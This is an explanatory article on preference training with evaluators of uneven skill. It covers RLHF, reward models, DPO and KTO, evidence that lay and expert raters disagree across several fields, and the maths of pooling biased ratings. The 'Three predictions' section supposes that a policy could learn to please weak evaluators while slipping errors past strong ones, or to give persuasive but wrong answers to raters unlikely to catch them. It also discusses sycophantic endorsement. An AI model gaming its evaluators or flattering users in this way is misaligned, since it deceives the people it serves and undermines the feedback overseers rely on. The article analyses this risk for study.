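# Preference training with evaluators of uneven skill

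## Preference training and the people who supply the ratings

Preference training adjusts a language model so that evaluators approve of its answers more. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all say they use preference data or user feedback to train their models. The evaluators are paid raters, ordinary users or other language models. Only some of them can reliably tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, but the standard method gives all their judgments equal weight. Depending on how ratings affect the model's behaviour, such training might therefore favour answers that persuade the least skilled evaluators without being rejected by the most skilled.

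### How ratings become behaviour

Before preference training starts, a model has learned to predict text and has been trained on example answers, many of them written by people. Good examples take a long time to write, and a quality such as tone often has no single right version. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

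Preference training starts by sampling two or more answers to the same question from the model under training, which researchers call the policy. An evaluator then picks the best answer. The comparison can also include answers from other models. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check recent sources. The evaluator preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct. The vote alone does not show whether the evaluator knew the fact or merely liked the longer, more careful reply.

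People are too slow to grade every answer that a policy writes during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the evaluators' choices. It is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the score *r*, in place of the next word. A standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

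If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores one point higher, its chance is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses the question and the two answers but has no term for the person who chose between them.

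The policy then practises against the reward model. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point:

$$R = r - \tau \log \frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{answer})}$$

Here π is the probability that the policy now gives the answer, π with the subscript "start" is the probability before this stage of training, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy tends to find odd answers that the reward model overrates. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues removed it on a task that rewarded cheerful prose, and got strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily" (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). People in that project supplied at most 60,000 choices, while the policy wrote two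 million answers for the reward model to score, so any tendency the reward model picked up from its evaluators was applied many times.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. But chatbot users mostly see one answer at a time and click thumbs up, thumbs down or nothing. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed *KTO* to train directly on such votes, which can come from anonymous users, without paired comparisons. It compares how likely the policy is to give an answer with how likely the starting model was to give it. A thumbs-up pushes this ratio up and a thumbs-down pushes it down, and the push fades as the ratio moves far from a running baseline. KTO is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people feel losses more keenly than equal gains. A developer can accordingly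 give a thumbs-down more weight, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives equal weights as the default. On models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO.

### Where the ratings come from

The first raters were paid workers, and their unevenness showed at once. Ziegler and colleagues hired workers through the data-labelling company Scale AI to pick the best of four summaries. They instructed the workers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The trained model lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The workers preferred its output to human-written summaries in 96% of the Reddit cases and 84% of the news cases. The researchers, who had not wanted this result, explained that raters can check for copied text very quickly, so some probably checked for little more. Favouring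 copied text was a reasonable rule, since copied sentences are usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each source, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, against at most 20 of 30 for the models that paraphrased.

Much of the same team tried again with closer supervision in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They gave raters paid training, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, answered questions in a shared chat room and fired the weakest. On one subset of comparisons, the raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Raters' agreement with the researchers still ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the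 most proficient on the easiest. The researchers' agreement with each other ranged from 65% to 80% on the same kinds of pairs, so the difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the spread, and weak raters only part of it. Most comparisons went to a single rater, so there was no second rating to catch a mistake.

AI developers still use paid raters. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data among the text used in reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also mentions human-preference data.

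Ratings from users are cheaper but less controlled. Nobody screens or instructs the users, and they choose when to vote. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of replies receive one, mostly in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing. A user who asks a factual question often does not know the answer, so she is poorly placed to grade the reply. Han and colleagues found that users gave hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct, and that the resulting reward model was poor at telling factual from non-factual replies. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI also describes using a training signal made from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and concedes that user feedback can favour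 agreeable answers.

The remaining source of ratings is the judge, a language model that a developer instructs to compare or grade answers. Liu and colleagues count such AI feedback among the recent extensions of RLHF. A small, cheap judge may grade prose well but miss a false step in a proof, so skill varies here too, between judges and between tasks. A judge is also a single evaluator used repeatedly, so it brings the same weaknesses to every answer, while the mistakes of a crowd partly cancel out.

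### What counts as skill

Suppose two evaluators each look at 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. The strong evaluator accepts 90 of the good answers and 10 of the bad. The weak evaluator accepts 80 of the good and 50 of the bad. Skill is the gap between the two acceptance rates, which is 80 percentage points for the strong evaluator and 30 for the weak one. An evaluator who accepts everything or nothing has no skill. An evaluator's skill also depends on the kind of task, so a doctor may be a strong evaluator of medical advice and a weak one of computer code.

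Some differences between ratings reflect taste rather than skill. A user who puts a heart on a warm goodbye has made no mistake, and Han and colleagues defend user feedback on the ground that trained annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. As a rough test, a rating reflects a lack of skill if the evaluator would withdraw it on learning a fact she had missed, and taste if she would keep it. Real ratings mix the two. Ziegler and colleagues describe how a rater must often choose between a summary that leaves something out and one that repeats itself, and honest people weigh such faults differently. Instructions settle some of this in advance. Raters on the OpenAI project behind *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) put helpfulness first while producing training data, then truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same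 person could reverse a verdict without any change in skill. Disagreement may also often be easier to resolve than a difference in taste, since the researchers in the Stiennon project agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other, though part of that figure may come from people politely giving way to colleagues.

An unskilled evaluator's mistakes can be random or can favor certain kinds of bad answer, and her acceptance rates can be the same in both cases. The weak evaluator above accepted 50 bad answers. If she picked them at random, no kind of bad answer has an advantage, and good answers still do better, at 80% against 50%. Suppose instead that 50 of the bad answers were confident and neatly formatted, and that she accepted all of those and none of the rest. Her overall rates are unchanged, but she now accepts polished bad answers more often than good ones,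 at 100% against 80%. Training on her ratings would therefore reward a policy for polish. Length, confidence, formatting and flattery are forms of surface appeal, meaning features that raise approval without making an answer more correct.

The early data contain traces of both forms. Random error makes two raters disagree with each other more than either disagrees with a careful expert, and a shared leaning does the opposite. Ziegler and colleagues measured how often two people chose the same option out of four, where guessing would give 25%:

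| Pair of people | Cheerful prose | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

On cheerful prose, the raters' judgments seem to match the researchers' with some random error added. On summaries, the raters agreed with each other more than with the researchers, as one would expect of people who share a shortcut such as checking for copied text. The researcher-rater figures have a margin of error of five points, so this is only suggestive, but it shows why agreement among raters is a poor measure of skill. In the 2022 OpenAI project, raters who had passed a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken one agreed 77.3% of the time.

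Collecting more ratings reduces random error. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority verdict of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, up from 72% for one rater. Three raters with independent errors would have reached about 81%. The shortfall could come from a shared bias, from pairs that everyone found hard, or from noise in the researchers' own choices. Extra votes can't correct a bias that all raters share, and training tends to enlarge it. In Meta's data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. After training with the heaviest weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye to users who were still talking. Hearts rose by 28%, while the score from a separate helpfulness reward model, trained on expert annotators' choices, fell by 16%.

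Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, gave the difficulty its name. RLHF methods treat all feedback as if it came from one person, they argue, when its reliability depends on who gave it and on how well that person knows the part of the task in question. They cite the Stiennon project as a case where raters "specialize"; Stiennon and colleagues did write separate instructions for judging Reddit summaries and news summaries. In their formal version, each evaluator has a reliability β that changes with the pair of answers on show:

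$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{\beta r_A}}{e^{\beta r_A}+e^{\beta r_B}}$$

An evaluator with β = 0 chooses at random, while one with β = 3 prefers an answer that is one point better 95% of the time. The training algorithm has no access to β, so choosing evaluators and questions well requires some way of estimating expertise. Because β is never negative in this model, the weakest evaluators only guess. The model therefore leaves out the most damaging bias, which is a reliable preference for worse answers that are better presented.

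### Three predictions

What should a policy learn from evaluators of such uneven skill? There are three rival predictions.

In the hopeful case, the policy improves for everyone. Random errors average out across thousands of ratings, weak and strong evaluators consistently reward only real quality, and the reward model judges quality better than most of the people whose ratings trained it. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" offers some support. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size without that training. The raters' choices agreed fairly well with the researchers'.

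A more worrying prediction is that the policy settles on answers that please weak evaluators and still pass strong ones. These answers could be harmless, if they are correct and merely add some padding and flattery that strong evaluators tolerate and weak ones enjoy. They could also be wrong in places that even strong evaluators seldom check; the strong evaluator in the example above let through 10 bad answers in 100. Ziegler's copier is an early and fairly harmless example of a similar case. It was accurate enough to pass the researchers' check, and it was popular for a reason they had not intended. How far the policy moves in this direction depends partly on how pooling combines conflicting votes into a single score.

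The last prediction is that the policy learns to give sound answers to people who would catch an error and persuasive ones to people who would not. It needs some clue about who is rating to do this, and the user's vocabulary or the kind of question she asks may provide one. Meta's reward model took up to ten turns of the conversation as input when scoring a reply, so it could in principle learn which kinds of users would give a particular reply a heart.

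Approval ratings alone are not enough to distinguish these three possibilities, because weak evaluators' approval rises in all of them. Someone has to check whether the answers are correct, separately for those shown to strong evaluators and those shown to weak ones.

| Prediction | Correctness of answers to strong evaluators | Correctness of answers to weak evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Improves for everyone | Rises | Rises |
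| Pleases the weak, passes the strong | Lags behind approval | Lags behind approval, by about as much |
| Treats the groups differently | Holds or rises | Falls |

The answer may well differ by task. Anyone can compare a summary with a short Reddit post in a minute or two, so the hopeful prediction has a good chance of being right for that task. When checking an answer takes hours of work or years of training, far more bad answers will get past the weak evaluators, and some will get past the strong ones too.

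## How expert and lay evaluators disagree

Lay evaluators' mistakes are partly random and partly consistent. An individual's vote is usually hard to predict, but as a group they tend to lean towards approval and towards answers that read well. An early sign of this came from imitation models, which developers had trained cheaply on ChatGPT's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reported that crowd workers rated these models about as highly as ChatGPT, although the models had mostly copied its style and showed little improvement on tests of factual knowledge.

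Comparing the two groups' choices can separate random error from a lean. Say that experts prefer AI-written text to human-written text in a share *p* of comparisons, and that a lay evaluator gives the experts' verdict except in a share ε of cases, where she flips a coin. Her own share is then

$$p_{\text{lay}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{expert}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

which always lies between the experts' share and 50%. If experts choose the AI text 30% of the time, careless lay evaluators should choose it between 30% and 50% of the time. A lay group that comes out at 60%, or at 20%, has a preference of its own. Whether that preference is a mistake is a separate matter, and depends on whether the question had a right answer.

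### Literary writing

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides data for this test. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had the same task of writing up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors. Each worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the content.

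Readers then saw pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. Some readers were the MFA writers, who never judged their own work. The others were 516 college-educated people from the recruitment site Prolific, with no special training in literature. In some trials, readers chose the better-written passage. In others, they also saw a passage by the real author and chose the one closer to that author's style. For each of 150 pairs, three MFA readers and 19 general readers made each kind of choice.

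In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Three MFA readers and 21 general readers judged 90 pairs from this round, bringing the total to 10,920 judgments.

Each result is an odds ratio, the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. A ratio above 1 favours the AI. Because each reader had to pick one of two passages, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, which makes preferences look stronger than they were. A ratio of 0.13 means that readers picked the AI passage about 27% of the time, though it seems to show an eightfold preference for human writing. In the table, the percentages for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios, and those for fine-tuned models are the researchers' own estimates.

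| Odds ratio (share choosing the AI passage) | MFA readers, style | MFA readers, quality | General readers, style | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned models | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

General readers split about evenly when judging the style of the prompted models. On quality, most of them preferred the AI prose, while most experts preferred the human prose. General readers also hardly agreed with each other. Their kappa score on quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for MFA readers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single general reader's vote therefore gave very little information, but several thousand votes together showed a clear preference for AI prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which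 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones.

After fine-tuning, the MFA readers reversed their verdict and preferred the AI passages on both measures, and their agreement on quality rose to 0.67. General readers also shifted toward the AI passages and preferred them more strongly than the experts did, at 80% and 70%. If general readers had shared the experts' preferences but judged with more random error, their figures would have been closer to 50% than the experts' were, so here too they had a leaning of their own.

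In the first round, the experts were apparently marking down habits of AI prose that general readers either missed or didn't mind. Among the prompted passages, MFA readers' odds of choosing one for style fell about sixfold as its score on Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, went from the bottom of the scale to the top. General readers' choices varied much less with the score. Clichés explained about 16% of the effect on the MFA readers before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and most of the experts' objection disappeared along with the habits. This could mean that the writing had improved or that the models had shed the particular marks by which experts recognise poor writing, and no independent measure of quality exists to decide between the two.

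There is also no correct answer to which passage is better written. Which passage better matches an author's style comes closer to having one, since readers could compare each passage with the author's own writing. The MFA readers had trained in the same kind of programme as the writers of the human passages, and may have shared their tastes.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, treat such gaps as real differences in what readers value. They reanalysed five public datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Lay readers in one dataset preferred AI stories 57.6% of the time, literature students in another 23%, and experts in two others 13% and 2%. These figures exaggerate the effect of expertise, because the groups read different texts. The lay readers compared film synopses by a small model with synopses by average writers. One group of experts compared AI writing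 with stories from *The New Yorker*, and the other compared it with synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron.

A second analysis in the same paper avoids some of these problems. Marco and colleagues trained a small program for each reader to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer from 17 measurable features, then grouped readers by the features that mattered most. Although the method had no information about who was an expert, it produced one group of mainly lay readers and another of mainly critics and writers. The lay group's choices depended more on sentence length, grammatical complexity, vocabulary and ease of reading, while the experts' depended more on the variety of themes, the rhythm of the sentences and the movement of emotion through the story. Literature students fell into both groups. Purely random votes would not produce these groups, although differences between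 the datasets may account for part of the pattern.

Much of the gap between expert and lay ratings of fiction is probably a difference in taste. A rough test for this is whether an evaluator would keep her rating after learning something she had missed. A reader who enjoys a familiar phrase may still enjoy it after a critic explains that it is a cliché. Training on her votes would then give her what she wants, but make the model somewhat worse for readers who want something else.

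Lay people sometimes show no overall preference where experts do. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), 238 participants divided fairly evenly between two AI-made versions of some survey questions, while most of the 13 experts chose the same version each time. The experts also rated that version as more specific. There was no correct choice, and the lay split could reflect either indifference or random error.

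### Medical advice

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each AI answer, and by their ratings 56% had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy. The researchers then showed 96 lay people ten answers each, without naming the source, from a pool of 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate AI answers and 30 answers by doctors.

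The lay people called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. The gap between the first two figures, which measures their skill, is only eight percentage points. They were also about as willing to follow the inaccurate advice (an average score of 3.85 out of 5) as the accurate advice (4.00).

Clarity may explain some of this, since people who can't judge whether an answer is medically accurate can still tell whether they understand it. Participants rated the AI answers about 4.5 out of 5 for ease of understanding, whether the answers were accurate or not. The doctors' replies, which were often hurried and full of typing errors, got 4.0.

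The accuracy labels have problems of their own. An answer counted as inaccurate even if one physician marked it "Yes" for accuracy and the other three marked it "Maybe". The physicians also knew that they were rating AI answers. When Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to rate the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they rated the two sets about equally accurate. Physicians who knew the source marked the AI answers down sharply. Some of the "inaccurate" answers were therefore probably acceptable, and the lay people who trusted them were probably less mistaken than they appear from the headline figures.

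Newer models make fewer errors. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions that patients had posted on Reddit. Physicians flagged an invented fact in fewer than 1% of their ratings for any model. They still rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm, while lay people rated all three models about equally well.

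The two groups answered different questions. Physicians scored accuracy and harm, while lay people scored ease of understanding, trustworthiness and how easily they could act on the advice. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. Among Gemini's, more accurate answers tended to win more lay trust. Afolabi and colleagues call the two groups "generally aligned", which fits the favourable ratings from both but leaves out that only one group could see a difference.

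A similar failure to notice flaws appeared with advice for people whose partners or acquaintances use phones and other devices to stalk or control them. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), experts judged 22 answers to be perfect. Participants' ratings of how confident they felt about an answer and how hard it was to follow did not differ significantly between these answers and the imperfect ones. The experts' judgment was the standard of correctness here, and incomplete advice could put someone in danger.

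These medical and safety studies mostly show that lay people fail to penalise errors, not that they prefer them. An evaluator who accepts nearly everything doesn't directly train a model to write bad answers, but she chooses between two answers by whatever else she can easily see, such as clarity and polish.

### Emotional support

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found a more obvious lean, with crowd workers tending to give higher scores than experts. Three experts and a larger number of crowd workers rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. People wrote all the supportive messages, so suspicion of AI did not affect the ratings. The raters answered 21 questions, such as how far a message would make someone feel understood, drawn from three existing frameworks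 for measuring empathy and a fourth that the researchers introduced. Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21, whereas purely random error would have put them higher on about half. Many of the questions measure nearly the same thing, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 18 separate results would be.

One supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts saw this as dismissive because it turned one person's trouble into something that happens to everyone. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged her to say more or showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that experts marked as dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters give credit for good intentions, while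 experts look at what the message does. Averaging several crowd workers' scores did not close the gap, as one would expect if crowd workers are biased in the same direction.

The crowd workers were wrong by the definitions in the four frameworks. For nine of the questions, however, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had received the support, and on six of these the crowd's ratings were closer to the recipients' than the experts' were. If a message is meant to comfort, its recipient is a fairly good authority on whether it worked. But the researchers offer another explanation for the similar ratings: recipients and crowd workers may both have scored generously out of politeness.

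Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who vented or asked for advice on Reddit. They distinguished soothing the user, offering her another way to see the situation ("reframing") and agreeing with her account of what happened and who was to blame ("endorsing"). Two annotators with counselling training marked where each behaviour occurred. About three lay raters per reply did the same, and the researchers took their majority vote.

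| Behaviour | Lay majority saw it when both experts did | Lay majority saw it when both experts did not |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 14% |

In each row the gap between the two figures is about 46 points, so lay raters were equally skilled at spotting all three behaviours. But they often saw soothing where the experts saw none, and often missed endorsement that both experts had noticed. Both mistakes make a reply look better than it is to anyone who worries about flattery. A more innocent explanation is that unsure raters may guess whatever is usual, since soothing is very common in such replies and endorsement much less so. The endorsement figure also rests on only 30 cases, with a margin of error from 42% to 75%.

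In the same study, GPT-5.6 endorsed more and reframed less when told to answer as a close friend than when told to answer as a therapist. Lay raters gave the two versions almost the same score for helpfulness, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4, so preference training on their ratings would have done almost nothing to discourage the friend version's uncritical agreement. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that such agreement is not always a fault, because some users really have been treated unfairly. The two experts agreed only moderately on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40. In this study and in Kumar's, language-model judges came closer to the experts than the lay raters did.

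### Code, science and law

Judgments of code are easier to check, since code either does what it should or doesn't. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines stating a condition that the program should satisfy. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident in their judgments of both. Although they were all programmers, they were more likely to accept an incorrect assertion than to reject a correct one. Explanations in plain English didn't help overall.

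Presentation also influenced expert programmers. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers an AI-written solution to a programming problem, with explanatory comments for some and without them for others. They then measured how closely each programmer's own submission resembled the AI's code. Comments increased the resemblance regardless of the programmer's expertise. Comments don't change what code does, so they don't affect whether it is correct, but they do make it easier to follow and check, which gives a skilled programmer some reason to prefer commented code.

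Scientists seem to have a similar weakness with references. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts tested a system that answers questions about research papers. Most wanted the system to admit when it lacked the information rather than attempt an answer that might be unreliable, and some worried that believable errors would mislead the general public. But when answers came with full citations, only one of the ten set out to check them. The others found wrong citations by accident. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) considered dense answers with many references better, whether or not the references were credible. A citation is plainly right or wrong, but checking it takes time, so a model that learned to add plausible references could please lay readers and fool most experts too.

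There is evidence about which legal advice lay people prefer, but less evidence that their preferences are mistaken. Researchers writing in Stuff report that people without legal training were more willing to act on ChatGPT's legal advice than on lawyers' when they did not know the source. This finding alone does not show that they chose the worse advice.

### When experts are no better

Experts often share the lay preference for AI answers, which makes that preference weaker evidence of gullibility. In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, physicians at every level of clinical experience ranked answers from GPT-4 and Meta AI above answers by other physicians. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians who did not know the source rated human answers to complex medical questions slightly higher for reliability and clarity, though the overall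 scores did not differ significantly. Accuracy mattered in both studies, but they measured physicians' opinions and had no answer key to settle the difference.

Lay people also sometimes reach the experts' verdict. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, patients and physicians compared answers about these diseases, and both groups most often put Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Google Search last. Agreement may have been easier because a chatbot's answer differs so much from a page of search results. The physicians also rated medical correctness, which is a question of fact, yet they hardly agreed with each other on individual ratings. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, a single physician's ratings scored 0.11, and the average of five physicians' ratings scored 0.38. If lay people had been judged against one of these physicians,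 much of their apparent error would have come from the physician's ratings.

Expertise may add very little on close comparisons. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) studied answers that people and GPT-4o had written from retrieved web passages. Five crowd workers compared each of 1,352 pairs on seven aspects, such as coverage and coherence. For about a fifth of the pairs, the workers reached no majority on most aspects. Three of the researchers then judged 30 of these hard pairs as experts. Agreement among the experts was 0.03, where 0 is chance, compared with −0.07 among the crowd workers on the hard pairs. The experts chose "neutral" more often, while the crowd workers tended to pick a side. Forcing a choice between two equally good answers adds noise to the training data or makes the label depend on an irrelevant feature.

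This check covered only pairs that the researchers had selected for being hard, so it provides little evidence of how experts and crowds compare on ordinary pairs. It also left out factual correctness, because judging that would have required closely comparing each answer with its sources. The study therefore could not detect when evaluators got the facts wrong, and both groups could have rated a false but well-organised answer highly.

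*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should study disagreement among experts on subjective tasks rather than treat it merely as noise to remove from the data. For preference training, this means that an expert is not always a strong evaluator. A physician who spots a dangerous dose is a strong evaluator of that answer, but she may be no better than her patient at choosing between two safe answers that differ in tone.

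## What happens when unequal ratings are pooled into one reward

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so training it merges the judgments of evaluators who disagree. Merging mostly just weakens the training signal if weak evaluators make only random mistakes, but if they share a bias, it can give a wrong answer the highest score.

### Random error and shared leanings

In the Bradley-Terry model, an evaluator with reliability β chooses answer A over answer B with probability σ(β(r_A − r_B)), where σ(x) is short for 1/(1 + e^−x). If evaluator *j* supplies a share w_j of the ratings, A wins this share of all the comparisons:

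$$P = \sum_j w_j\,\sigma\big(\beta_j (r_A - r_B)\big)$$

A reward model trained without rater identities fits a single reward gap, log(P / (1 − P)), to the pooled share P.

Suppose A is better by two points. An evaluator with β = 1 chooses it 88% of the time, and one with β = 0 guesses. If each kind supplies half the ratings, A wins 69% of the comparisons and the fitted gap is 0.8 points. If guessers supply 90% of the ratings, A wins 54% and the gap falls to 0.15. Adding more guessers shrinks the gap further, but A stays ahead as long as some evaluators have a positive β and none has a negative one. Some methods, such as the CrowdBT model described in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), estimate each evaluator's reliability and use it to weight their votes.

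Allowing β to be negative would not capture a leaning towards polish. It would mean that the evaluator prefers the worse answer in every pair, including gibberish over a good answer, and hardly anyone rates like that. A more realistic model adds a second term:

$$P_j(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_j (q_A - q_B) + \alpha_j (s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here *q* is an answer's quality, *s* is its surface appeal, and α_j is how strongly evaluator *j* responds to surface appeal. If a wrong answer is one point lower in quality than the correct one and one point higher in surface appeal, a strong evaluator with β = 2.2 and α = 0 prefers the wrong answer 10% of the time. A weak evaluator with β = 0.6 and α = 2 prefers it 80% of the time, because its surface appeal outweighs its lower quality. She would choose correctly 65% of the time if the two answers had equal surface appeal.

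If a share *w* of the ratings comes from such weak evaluators, the wrong answer wins 0.8*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) of the comparisons. This is more than half when *w* is above 4/7, or about 57%. If the weak evaluators guessed at random instead, the wrong answer would win 0.5*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) of the comparisons, which is less than half as long as some ratings come from strong evaluators.

Collecting more ratings does not move this threshold. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a simple formula that shows why. The paper hypothesizes, without data, that stressful working conditions may shift raters' judgments, but the formula applies to any shared leaning. If a fraction *f* of the ratings carry a shift of δ in the chance of choosing some answer, the pooled chance shifts by *f*δ, however many ratings there are. In one of the paper's illustrations, a fifth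 of the ratings carry a shift of 15 percentage points, so the pooled chance shifts by three points.

A shift of three percentage points in the pooled ratings can more than triple the odds that the trained model gives the favoured answer over the other. If the share of ratings favouring an answer rises from 50% to 53%, that answer gains a reward advantage of 0.12. Policy training then multiplies its odds by e^(0.12/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At τ = 0.1, this factor is about 3.3.

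Shared errors also make agreement among evaluators look like stronger evidence than it is. If *k* evaluators' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard approximation says that together they are worth

$$k_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent evaluators. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. By the same formula, no number of extra judges with that correlation could bring the panel above 2.6.

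Using different models as judges makes their errors only somewhat more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The errors of two judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, nobody has directly measured the corresponding figure for the people who rate answers in RLHF.

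### A hidden Borda count

With only two answers, pooling amounts to a majority vote. With more than two, it follows a different rule, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) identified in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rating but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as who gave it. They proved that a standard reward model then ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is its average share of the vote against the *n* answers in the pool:

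$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the reward model ranks answers by their average win rates. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the answer with the higher actual win rate must also have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO, which has no separate reward model, produces the same ordering.

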